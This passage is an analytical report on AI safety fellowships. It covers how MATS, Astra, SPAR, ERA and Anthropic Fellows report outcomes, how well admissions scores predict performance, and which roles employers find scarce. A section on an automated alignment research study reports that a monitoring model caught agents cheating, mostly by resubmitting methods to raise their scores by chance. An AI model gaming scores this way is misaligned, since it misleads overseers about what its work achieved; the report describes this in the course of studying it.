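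These figures are probably too low, because people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, but they give a first idea of how common double counting is. Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. One reader disagreed and compared these fellows to students who do several internships before they graduate. Both could be right about different people, since a second fellowship may teach someone a new kind of research or only provide an income while they look for work.

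### Claims from other fellowships

Other programmes publish even less about how they get their results:

| Fellowship | Published outcome | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Previous cohorts; no head count |
| Astra | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort; no head count |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety | Past cohorts; more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 |
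| SPAR | Conference papers and full-time job offers | No rates; 309 participants in autumn 2025 |
| ERA | 27 named alumni at relevant organisations | More than 200 fellows |

LASR Labs has the highest figure, but its wording allows it to count more people. "Have gone on to work" includes someone who left a safety job after six months, while Constellation counts only people who are in such jobs now. LASR's examples also include a grantmaker and people doing safety research for a doctorate, and a programme that counts only full-time jobs would leave out the doctoral students. LASR's cohorts have only about a dozen people, so it could settle most of these doubts by publishing an anonymous table of what each former participant does.

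Constellation gives its figure only for Astra's first cohort, which avoids counting people who have just finished and gives a result for a whole cohort. But Constellation does not say how many people were in that cohort or whether it traced them all. The page also includes stories from successful fellows, including Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who began the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* during Astra and then co-founded the AI Futures Project. If their account is right, Astra contributed to a new organisation as well as filling jobs at existing ones, and the 80% figure does not capture that contribution.

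SPAR has grown much faster than the evidence about it. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reports that participants have had papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences and received job offers, but gives no numbers. When it later announced that it had raised $50 million, Kairos said it expected to accept well over 500 people in the next round. Thomas-Walters notes that Kairos supported its fundraising with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Even a placement rate would need careful interpretation, because SPAR is part-time and many participants remain students. The share who publish a paper or enter a full-time fellowship within a year would be a fairer measure, as long as Kairos also checked how many had done so before joining.

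ERA's *Alumni outcomes* relies on examples, with twelve testimonials and a list of 27 alumni. One fellow writes that they probably would not be in their current job without the programme. Such accounts help explain what mentoring did for someone, particularly when they mention specific advice or introductions. But ERA picked the 27 alumni from more than 200, so the list doesn't show what share of all fellows entered the field. The list also seems to be out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while her profile on the same page lists Microsoft as her employer.

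In 2023, ERA wrote that a similar post about alumni careers was not meant as proof of impact, and that it was conducting a separate evaluation that it might publish.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its former fellows joined its staff. This figure is the most reliable of these in one respect, because Anthropic knows whom it employs without needing a survey. It also reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, which outsiders can check. The 35% leaves out safety jobs at other organisations, so it is not comparable with the 80% or 90% claimed elsewhere.

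But Anthropic's fellowship is also a recruitment programme, and the company could have hired some of these people directly. Anthropic can investigate this better than most programmes can, because it should have records of which fellows had already applied for a permanent job there, how far they got, and whether the same teams hired people of similar ability who had never been fellows.

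## Application scores as predictors of later performance

A rejection from a fellowship can delay someone's career by a year, and some people take it as a sign that they should give up on AI safety. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well programmes can predict who will do good research. This also matters to evaluators who compare fellows with rejected applicants, because the better admissions scores predict careers, the more that comparison will overstate the programme's effect.

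### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), the analysis that also covers the 2025 alumni survey. It is dated 10 May 2026 and contains 31 short studies of applications, mentors' ratings and later publications. Whoever wrote it had access to applicants' records and was advising MATS on its next round, which suggests they worked at or for MATS, but the website names no author or owner to confirm this. Its notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant, so a language model may have done some of the work. As with the alumni survey, some of the written conclusions contradict the tables, which are more reliable.

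About 2,200 people applied to MATS. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written marking guides. In the empirical track, which attracted about three-quarters of applicants, the roughly 600 with the best scores went on to the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors reviewed and ranked them, sometimes after an interview or a work test. MATS made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants, and waitlisted about 63 more people.

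The score for the empirical track, which the analysis calls the composite, runs from 0 to 4:

Composite = (0.50 × R × m) + (0.35 × T) + (0.15 × S)

T = (0.50 × E) + (0.30 × W) + (0.20 × M)

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. T combines machine learning engineering (E), software engineering (W) and mathematics (M). The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors she has chosen, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

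Suppose an applicant scores 3 on every component. With directly relevant experience, her composite is 3.0. If her research was in a distant field, it falls to 2.4:

(0.50 × 3 × 0.60) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.4

That is slightly below the average for people who reached the last stage. The multiplier makes sense for a mentor who has only twelve weeks with each fellow, but it favours people who already work on similar problems over an accomplished physicist whom the fellowship might redirect to AI safety. A high composite score therefore partly reflects that someone was already moving into the field.

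### Predicting whom mentors choose

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the 31 studies, tests whether mentors want the applicants with high composite scores. It uses the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. The AUC is 0.5 if the score predicts no better than chance and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

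Among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, of whom mentors ranked 147, the AUC was 0.82. Among the 791 who reached the last stage, it was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.72. (The total is above 600 partly because MATS also let people through on other grounds.)

The figure of 0.82 sounds impressive but means very little. MATS used the composite to decide whom mentors would see, and mentors seldom rank people they never see. Imagine that MATS had handed out scores at random and sent the top 791 people to mentors, who then ranked 147 of them without regard to the score. Each ranked applicant would have a higher score than all 892 people who missed the cut and, on average, than half of the 644 unranked people in the last stage:

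AUC = (892 + 0.5 × 644) ÷ 1,536 ≈ 0.79

Random numbers would have done nearly as well as the composite. According to the analysis, 0.68 is the more realistic figure, meaning that the composite correctly ranks the people in about two out of three pairs.

Adjusting the formula would not help much. Staff chose the weights by judgement, but *Are the composite weights right?* finds that weights fitted to mentors' choices would have raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71 among people with complete scores. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* evaluates adding other information, including the coding test and a test of research judgement. The best addition raised the AUC by about 0.05, and this increase could be due to chance.

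*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* nevertheless recommends that MATS reject roughly the bottom 30–40% of applicants at the last stage, arguing that this would save mentors time "without dropping anyone who had a real chance". But its table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the highest. These percentages imply that 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table were in the bottom four-tenths, so a 40% cut could have removed a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

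Some low scorers probably reached the last stage for reasons the composite doesn't capture. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 people who had failed the second stage but had trained with one of the mentors. Eight were later ranked, probably through that mentor's separate selection process. The mentor had seen their work, but may also have favoured them.

### Range restriction

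Being ranked is still only a prediction. To learn whether fellows did well, the analysis uses the ratings mentors gave them during the programme, which exist only for people MATS admitted. That makes any admissions score look weaker than it is, a problem called range restriction. In this invented example, a programme scores eight applicants and admits the top four. We can see how all eight would have performed:

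| Applicant | Admissions score | Later performance, 8 being best | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | 3 | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | No |
| D | 4 | 4 | No |
| E | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| F | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| G | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| H | 8 | 6 | Yes |

Among all eight applicants, the person with the higher score performs better in 24 of the 28 pairs. The rank correlation is 0.86, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for identical ones. Among the four people admitted, the higher scorer performs better in only 3 of 6 pairs, and the correlation is 0. The programme sees the later performance of only these four and might conclude that its score was worthless, although selecting by score had admitted the four best applicants.

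MATS had applicants take a commercial coding test, CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, based on 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort. The analysis calls this a paradox, presents it more confidently than its other findings, and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

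Range restriction could explain much of the paradox, and trade-offs in admissions could explain more. Someone with a poor coding score usually gets in only if the rest of their application is excellent, while a brilliant programmer may get in with a weaker research record. Good coders will therefore tend to be weaker at other things than the other people admitted, which can cancel out a real advantage from coding or even make the correlation between coding scores and later performance negative.

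MATS can't use the coding test to tell which of its fellows will do best, but it might choose worse fellows if it stopped using the test. It could find out by hiding the coding scores of a random half of its applicants from reviewers, then comparing how the fellows chosen from each half perform. A smaller, unplanned trial is already under way. In summer 2026 MATS sent 14 people to the last stage because of outstanding coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. If any of those five became fellows, their ratings will provide some evidence, but there will be too few to show whether the test improves selection.

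### Predicting how fellows perform

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, background and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, scores from MATS's own reviewers. Together these features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The summary of the analysis gives the share as "at most" about 25%, but the figures for the eighth and ninth cohorts are higher.

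Explained variance measures how much a model reduces squared errors compared with predicting the cohort's average for everyone. The typical error falls by a smaller percentage, about 19% for a model that explains 34% of the variance and only 4% for one that explains 8%. A mentor using the best of these models would still be badly wrong about many fellows.

Even these figures are probably too high for the people MATS admitted. The models for the eighth and ninth cohorts used at least seven features for only 67 and 55 fellows, so they would fit some patterns that arose by chance. Seven columns of random numbers would explain 11% and 13% of the variance on average. The usual correction for this lowers the eighth cohort's figure from 34% to about 26%, and the ninth's from 26% to about 15%. But range restriction has the opposite effect, so the same features might have explained more if MATS had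 admitted a wider mix of applicants.

Another problem is that mentors rate each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission, but the four marks behave like one overall impression. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single combined score captures 60–69% of the variation in the four marks, depending on the cohort, compared with not much more than 25% if the marks were unrelated. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a fellow's most visible success raises her other marks, but good researchers may simply be good at all four things. A second rating from someone else who knew the fellow's work would help separate the two explanations.

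Another measure of success is the grade reviewers give to the research plan that fellows write during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. An admissions score can't predict performance well if two measures of performance differ this much.

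Mentors' ratings also don't show whether MATS has become better at choosing people. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS moved some of the reviewing from individual mentors to a central team for the ninth. It concludes that changing the selection process probably won't improve quality much. But if mentors judge each fellow against others they have supervised recently, the average would stay the same even as each cohort got stronger.

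The most consistent predictor was the applicant's publication record, which was associated with mentors' ratings and with later publications. This helps MATS find productive researchers, though they may be the applicants who need the programme least. None of the scores measures how much a person would gain from MATS.

*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite with a measure that does not depend on mentors' opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a project within MATS and gave its applicants a five-hour engineering task, which they had designed independently of the composite. Among the 87 people who completed the task, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26, so a modest relationship is still possible. The correlation may be low partly because everyone who did the task had already passed several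 rounds of selection, and because half of the composite measures research skills, which the engineering task may not test.

### Students, doctors and employees

*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, by Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside, reports no correlation between participants' application scores for an effective altruism fellowship at Yale and their later engagement. The organisers checked the scores after noticing that a few people they had barely accepted became extremely engaged. They tentatively advised other groups with enough capacity to stop being selective. Commenters raised range restriction as a concern, since nobody knew how engaged the rejected applicants would have become. That objection is weaker for the spring rounds, when the fellowship accepted most applicants, but those groups were small.

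*Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, examined 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train doctors to do research, and a further 593 graduates of two medical schools for which it had more detailed records. Grades, admissions test scores and time out after college did not predict performance during training, later research effort or eventual workplace, and small samples can't explain this. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths gave the same result.

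Everyone in the study had been admitted to a demanding programme, so the bottom fifth were probably stronger than many rejected applicants. The study is therefore good evidence against using small differences in grades to choose between strong candidates, but much weaker evidence that a programme could ignore grades when it first sorts applications. MATS's composite predicts mentors' choices somewhat better than these metrics predicted careers, but mentors' choices are easier to predict. Its AUC of 0.68 is also just below 0.70, which Brass and colleagues give as a general guideline for acceptable discrimination.

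Research careers are easier to predict when there is more research to judge. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) reports on a study of 320,564 scientists by researchers in Poznań. Very few of those with low output between five and fourteen years after their first publication later rose to the top of their field. The study covers only people with at least 25 years of publishing experience, so it excludes those who left earlier. It also used a decade of each scientist's work, whereas many MATS applicants have one or two papers. This contrast suggests that a programme would learn more from a longer trial of someone's research than from reading their CV more closely.

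The Centre for Effective Altruism received 85 applications for an engineering job, according to *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer*. Of the 48 people who passed the first sift, 45 passed the screening interview, but only 8 of the 35 who then took a trial task passed it. The trial task was much more selective than the interview, but these figures don't show whether it selected the right person, because the organisation hired for a single post and could not see how the others would have done. Medicine has had longer to study how well selection methods predict performance, yet Lipman, Colbert and colleagues write in *A Systematic Review of Metrics Utilized in the Selection and Prediction* that many American hospitals still choose trainee doctors with tools that lack good evidence.

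### Rejected applicants

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks that newcomers take negative judgements of their ability too seriously. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, he writes that he has spoken to people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme rejected them. In December 2024, Chan thought the point had become more relevant because more people wanted to enter the field and more mentors had returned to their own research. As a result, he thought, programmes relied more on systems and rules of thumb to judge people.

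The MATS figures support his advice. One rejection is little reason to abandon a career, because the selection results often differ from mentors' judgements and the information used explains less than half of the variance in fellows' ratings. Several rejections are stronger evidence, but less so if each programme relies on the same sparse CV.

Some of what helps applicants also has little to do with how well they perform. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chance of being ranked more than any other type of reference did. Yet *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the ninth cohort, having such a reference did not help predict mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account. The analysis still recommends pointing these references out to reviewers, which would help people who already have connections in the field.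 It also finds that applicants seem to have lost out when detection software judged their writing to be machine-generated, and recommends that MATS make its rules on using AI more explicit.

The weak link between composite scores and later performance suggests that applicants with slightly different scores would not have had very different careers, which helps an evaluator compare applicants on either side of the cut. But mentors also relied on interviews, work tests and personal knowledge, so two applicants with the same composite score may differ in the qualities that led a mentor to choose one of them. MATS also did not apply its cut strictly. In the empirical track, 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth reached the last stage, while 42% of the second-highest fifth did not. An evaluator will need to know why staff made each exception.

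## What employers say is scarce

A fellow who gets a job in AI safety seldom knows who the runner-up was, but the employer considered both candidates. Interviews with employers can therefore provide evidence about how replaceable the fellow was that alumni surveys can't.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Most led a team or programme or had founded an organisation. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. John Teichman carried out all the interviews and wrote the report. He concentrated on technical work and spoke to fewer people about governance.

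He describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". He rarely states how many of the 23 interviewees held a given view, so readers can't tell whether it was widely shared or came from only a few of them.

Its central finding is that technical organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise others. There are plenty of talented juniors, and sometimes enough money to hire them, but each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before the quality of the work falls. If a nonprofit has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for twelve juniors, regardless of how many apply or how much donors offer. A fellowship that trains a hundred more juniors only increases competition for those twelve posts, but a fellowship that produces one new supervisor lets the nonprofit hire three more juniors.

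### How fellowships became a hiring channel

Organisations that lack the time to train people look for hires who need hardly any training. They also want strong evidence before making an offer, because a bad hire takes up supervision time that is already short. The employers MATS interviewed most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. They valued both above interviews, credentials and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

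A fellowship gives these employers a reference they can trust, from a mentor who has watched the newcomer work for months.

This explanation is convenient for MATS, whose report ends by inviting donations for its next programme. But some of the findings are unflattering, and MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Employers said that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. AI companies also tend to choose their own engineers for jobs adding safety methods to their products, because the work requires years of experience with large production systems, which most fellows don't have.

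If employers hire this way, a fellowship may have a high placement rate because it reveals good researchers whom employers would have missed, or because it gives some of many equally good people the only reference employers trust. MATS's admissions data give some reason to worry about the second explanation, because references from inside the field did not improve on reviewers' scores in predicting its ninth cohort's ratings. A mentor who has supervised someone for three months should be a better judge than a casual acquaintance, but nobody has checked how well mentors' references predict job performance.

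Employers suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation of qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. This would help hiring managers compare people, though the evaluations may be less informative than they appear if the separate marks again reflect one overall impression. Employers also suggested practice in large shared codebases, a broader grounding in forecasting and the economics of computing, and placements inside policy institutions.

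Some employers wanted to observe a candidate for more than three months. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce little research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Only three such trials fit into a three-month fellowship, so the rest of the increase would have to come from observing more people at once, which would take more time from already scarce supervisors.

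A four-week work trial may be long enough to show whether someone writes sound code and finishes experiments, but it is far too short to show whether they choose good problems without help. Work trials therefore suit junior posts better than the senior ones employers struggle to fill. They would also teach participants less than a fellowship does, so more of their value would come from selection.

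### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts the people employers want into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and develop an existing line of research. Connectors create new lines of research. Amplifiers make other people more productive by managing research and projects, or by turning technical results into something a government can use.

Employers currently want to hire mostly Iterators. Teichman explains that a typical organisation begins with one Connector who has a new agenda, and nearly everyone it hires afterwards iterates on that agenda. But most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers is also growing.

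A fellowship that trained people for today's vacancies would produce Iterators, but those vacancies might be gone by the time the trainees had some experience. It is hard to say how far to trust the forecast. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally assessed how well its similar 2024 report had held up. His impression was that the three types still made sense but the emphasis had shifted. For example, AI companies still want Iterators but would now like them to have exceptional research taste or some of a Connector's abilities.

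### The case for generalists

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (spring 2026) also concludes that senior researchers are scarce. She adds that research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher. Her evidence is only partly independent because, as she acknowledges, she relies heavily on MATS's publications, including Teichman's interviews. She also warns that she had been in the field for just four months.

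Her review has more detail on generalists, who run programmes, recruit staff, manage operations, make grants and found organisations. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but for jobs such as programme management they usually want someone who also understands AI safety. For a head of operations, they want seniority as well. According to Żurek, they find junior people who are committed to the mission and experienced managers who aren't. She cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

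80,000 Hours reports that one round of a fellowship at IAPS, a policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants.

Kairos and Constellation have made the fullest case that the training system causes this shortage. They point out that about 300 non-research fellows are expected in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. Researchers can progress through courses, bootcamps and fellowships, but a would-be programme manager has no equivalent route. Since most fellowships select for research skills, she may have to rely on knowing the right people. Many people who would make good organisers become researchers instead, as most participants in Kairos's own fellowship for leaders of university groups have done.

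The two organisations responded by founding the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 people. The first round is planned for June to August 2026. Residents design a project, such as a conference or a recruitment service for small organisations, and carry it out with a budget and a mentor. The founders hope most residents looking for work will have a full-time job within a year of finishing.

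Kairos and Constellation made this argument while announcing a programme, and Żurek came into field-building through Constellation's Astra fellowship. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so fellowship places are split in roughly the same proportion as existing jobs. The imbalance is evidence of a shortage only if the field needs a higher share of generalists than it employs now. That may well be true of a field trying to grow quickly, but it needs separate evidence.

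The response to job advertisements is better evidence. Kairos and Constellation say that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between none and five meet the main requirements. If none do, the post stays empty and a new generalist would add a whole person's work, but if five do, the employer still has four in reserve after hiring one.

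Żurek wrote in her review that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism, but some readers doubted this. She replied to one that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no job title or professional community. Another reader, still unconvinced, pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements with decades of organising experience, and suggested that employers might be looking in the wrong places. If so, employers could relieve much of the shortage by teaching experienced organisers about AI, which should be quicker than waiting for graduates to gain ten years of management experience.

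### Are people scarce, or jobs?

Applicants who are repeatedly rejected could reasonably conclude that the field has too few jobs. Hundreds of people apply for a single opening, and one year's research fellows may outnumber everyone employed in the field the year before. MATS's interviews give this view some support, because a few large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but could not get permission to add staff.

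The shortage of people that employers describe is often compatible with a shortage of jobs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. But a research direction creates a job only if somebody agrees to pay a salary. 80,000 Hours says in a job advertisement, *Recruiting Associate / Specialist*, that the obstacle is the hiring process, because its teams could use many more people than its recruiters have time to hire.

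In unpublished research, Żurek found that many fellowships leave places unfilled even though they reject nearly everyone who applies. For policy fellowships, she thinks the reason may be that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. Programmes may also be setting the bar too high. Application scores predict performance so weakly that some of the people just below the bar would probably have done as well as those admitted, and admitting them would probably have cost little extra.

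Hiring records could settle much of this, because each kind of shortage should leave different traces:

| What is scarce | Time to fill a post | Re-advertising | The second-choice candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Short | Rare | Nearly as good; the employer would have liked to hire both |
| Suitable people | Long | Common | Much weaker, or there wasn't one |
| Supervisors | Short for juniors, long for seniors | Mostly senior posts | Good for junior posts, weak for senior ones |
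| Recruiting staff | Long, with delays between stages | Rare | Good, but may have taken another job by then |

Time to fill is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a slow employer can take six months to choose among twenty excellent people. Re-advertising is more informative, because an employer seldom repeats a search that produced someone it wanted. Information about the runner-up is the most useful. If employers recorded, for each hire, whether they would have offered the runner-up the job and how much worse they expected that person to be, evaluators could estimate replaceability directly. Employers would have to record this when they make the decision, because they soon forget it. Neither MATS nor Żurek reports any of these figures.

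The nearest substitute comes from 80,000 Hours, which searches its database for candidates and sends employers a shortlist. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and 24 placements with "some search-counterfactual effect", or about one for every 20 searches. The true number is probably higher, because employers don't always report whom they hired. "Some" is also vague, as it could cover both a person the employer had never heard of and one it would have found a month later.

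The service has grown since. Lucia De Santis, the main author of an August 2026 post advertising jobs at 80,000 Hours, wrote that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 counted 647 people whom hiring managers had contacted after a search and had not known about before. Employers evidently do not know about many candidates they would consider worth contacting. That points to poor matching as well as a lack of people, although the standard for contacting someone is much lower than the standard for hiring them.

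De Santis also reports that roughly half of the people eventually hired for these posts were never in the database, which holds more than 16,000 candidates, so employers quite often find someone suitable whom a specialist recruiter has missed. A public advertisement can also draw hundreds of applicants for a post that then goes to someone who came by another route. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board, and the 45 that gave usable answers said it supplied about a fifth of their top candidates. They also reported more weak applications than in 2024.

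The evidence points more to a shortage of supervisors and experienced generalists, alongside a surplus of juniors, than to a general shortage of people or jobs. But almost all of it comes from organisations that train or recruit people, and records from a few dozen employers would be stronger evidence than all of it combined.

### Automated research and junior jobs

Employers told MATS that AI was already changing who they need. Senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed and can explain what to fix. Juniors often accept what the agents write, and someone then has to rewrite the tangled code. Over the next two to five years, the employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work.

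*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, trained ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw how it scored on three to five public tests. They could not use the test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

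For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents found a better method for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each researcher earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also needed processors for training.

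The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed between 60% and 70% of the gap. Chen and colleagues treat the result as an argument for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

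Even so, trying variations on a known method until a score improves is a large part of an Iterator's work, and it is hard to compete with agents that do this for a few dollars an hour. In 30 further runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea and did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that on a well-defined problem, a few hours of guidance from an experienced person may add little to published research. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had first read a survey of earlier research, most of it by people.

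The study also appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower of its two titles is more accurate, because every behaviour in the study already had public tests. Most safety research is less well defined. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment also involves many tasks without a clear standard of success. Automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a company wrongly confident that its next model is safe.

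Checking for such errors is already a burden when the problem is easy to score. The agents in the experiment produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. A monitoring model, with a second review of whatever it flagged, found cheating in 39 of them, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. If senior researchers spend their time directing and checking agents, they will have less time for juniors, and the shortage of supervisors could get worse as the amount of research grows.

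Employers who respond by hiring fewer juniors will spend less time on supervision now, but today's juniors are the people who would be supervising in five years. No single employer has much reason to pay to train them, since they may leave for a competitor. Donor-funded fellowships could fill that gap if they taught people to judge research as well as carry it out. The employers MATS interviewed called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop, and several doubted that three months was long enough even to recognise it.

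## Placing people with both technical depth and policy connections

A government that wants to control dangerous AI models has to write rules that engineers can apply and courts will uphold. Suppose a parliament wants developers to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A law that says only that models must be safe gives the regulator nothing definite to check. Naming a particular test makes the law enforceable, but the test may be worthless within a year because its questions have leaked into the models' training data.

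Someone with technical experience would want the law to say how many times the developer must run the test. If a model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts, a developer who tries once has a 95% chance of finding nothing. After 50 independent attempts, that chance falls to about 8%:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

She would also ask whether the developer has to switch off the model's safeguards during the test and whether every update requires a new test.

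Someone with government experience would ask who can legally demand the results, what the regulator may do about a bad result, and whether officials can change the test without a new law. The technical and legal answers depend on each other. Requiring 50 attempts achieves little if the company can choose which ones to report, and a right to inspect the full records is useless to an agency if none of its staff can interpret them.

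Ministers also need to know what a test result means for the public. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a London organisation that studies AI policy and trains people for it. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Righetti and his reviewers were very uncertain about these numbers, but ministers can at least compare them with other risks, which they couldn't do with a test score.

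### Why the combination is rare

People learn technical and policy skills in different places. An engineer learns to test models at a company or in a computer science department, while a policy adviser learns how a bill gets through a committee by working for one of its members.

MATS Research interviewed fewer governance employers than technical ones. The governance employers said candidates mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They could learn these facts from a book, but employers also wanted a sense of political timing, good relationships with people in both parties and the patience to accept a partial win. Employers thought people had to learn these from mentors and from working in government.

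Even people with both technical depth and policy connections may be unable to take policy jobs. Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that American policy specialists usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and European ones in Brussels. Some posts also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. A Canadian engineer in London who understands American regulation well might still be ineligible for many of the jobs where she would be most useful.

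Technical people can also earn more outside policy. Anthropic's fellowship pays newcomers at an annual rate of about $200,000. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in American government, will pay its 2027 fellows $78,000 at junior level, $130,000 at mid-level and at least $190,000 at senior level, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The gap is wider in Europe. The programme now run by the Talos Network offered €2,000 a month, according to an older advertisement, *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*.

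Career incentives also discourage people from combining technical depth with policy connections. A researcher builds a reputation by publishing, but one who becomes a congressional aide may spend two years writing memos that only her boss reads. If she then returns to research, she has a gap in her publications and some of her technical knowledge is out of date.

It is hard to say how severe the shortage is. Żurek is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. The most comprehensive public account of hiring needs she found dates from 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and mainly describes a need for researchers who could develop new agendas. The newer data pointing to a shortage of people with both skills are unpublished, though they agree with what employers told MATS.

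### Three remedies

Field-builders have tried teaching policy to technical people, teaching technology to policy people, and funding government placements. Horizon and Talos combine training with placements. GovAI and IAPS run research fellowships, and Stanford teaches law and computer science students together.

| Programme | Selection | Length | Host | Funding | Published destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
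| Horizon | Expertise in a technology; no policy experience needed | Three months' part-time training, then up to two years | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | Donors | 100% of those who finished stayed in policy or public service |
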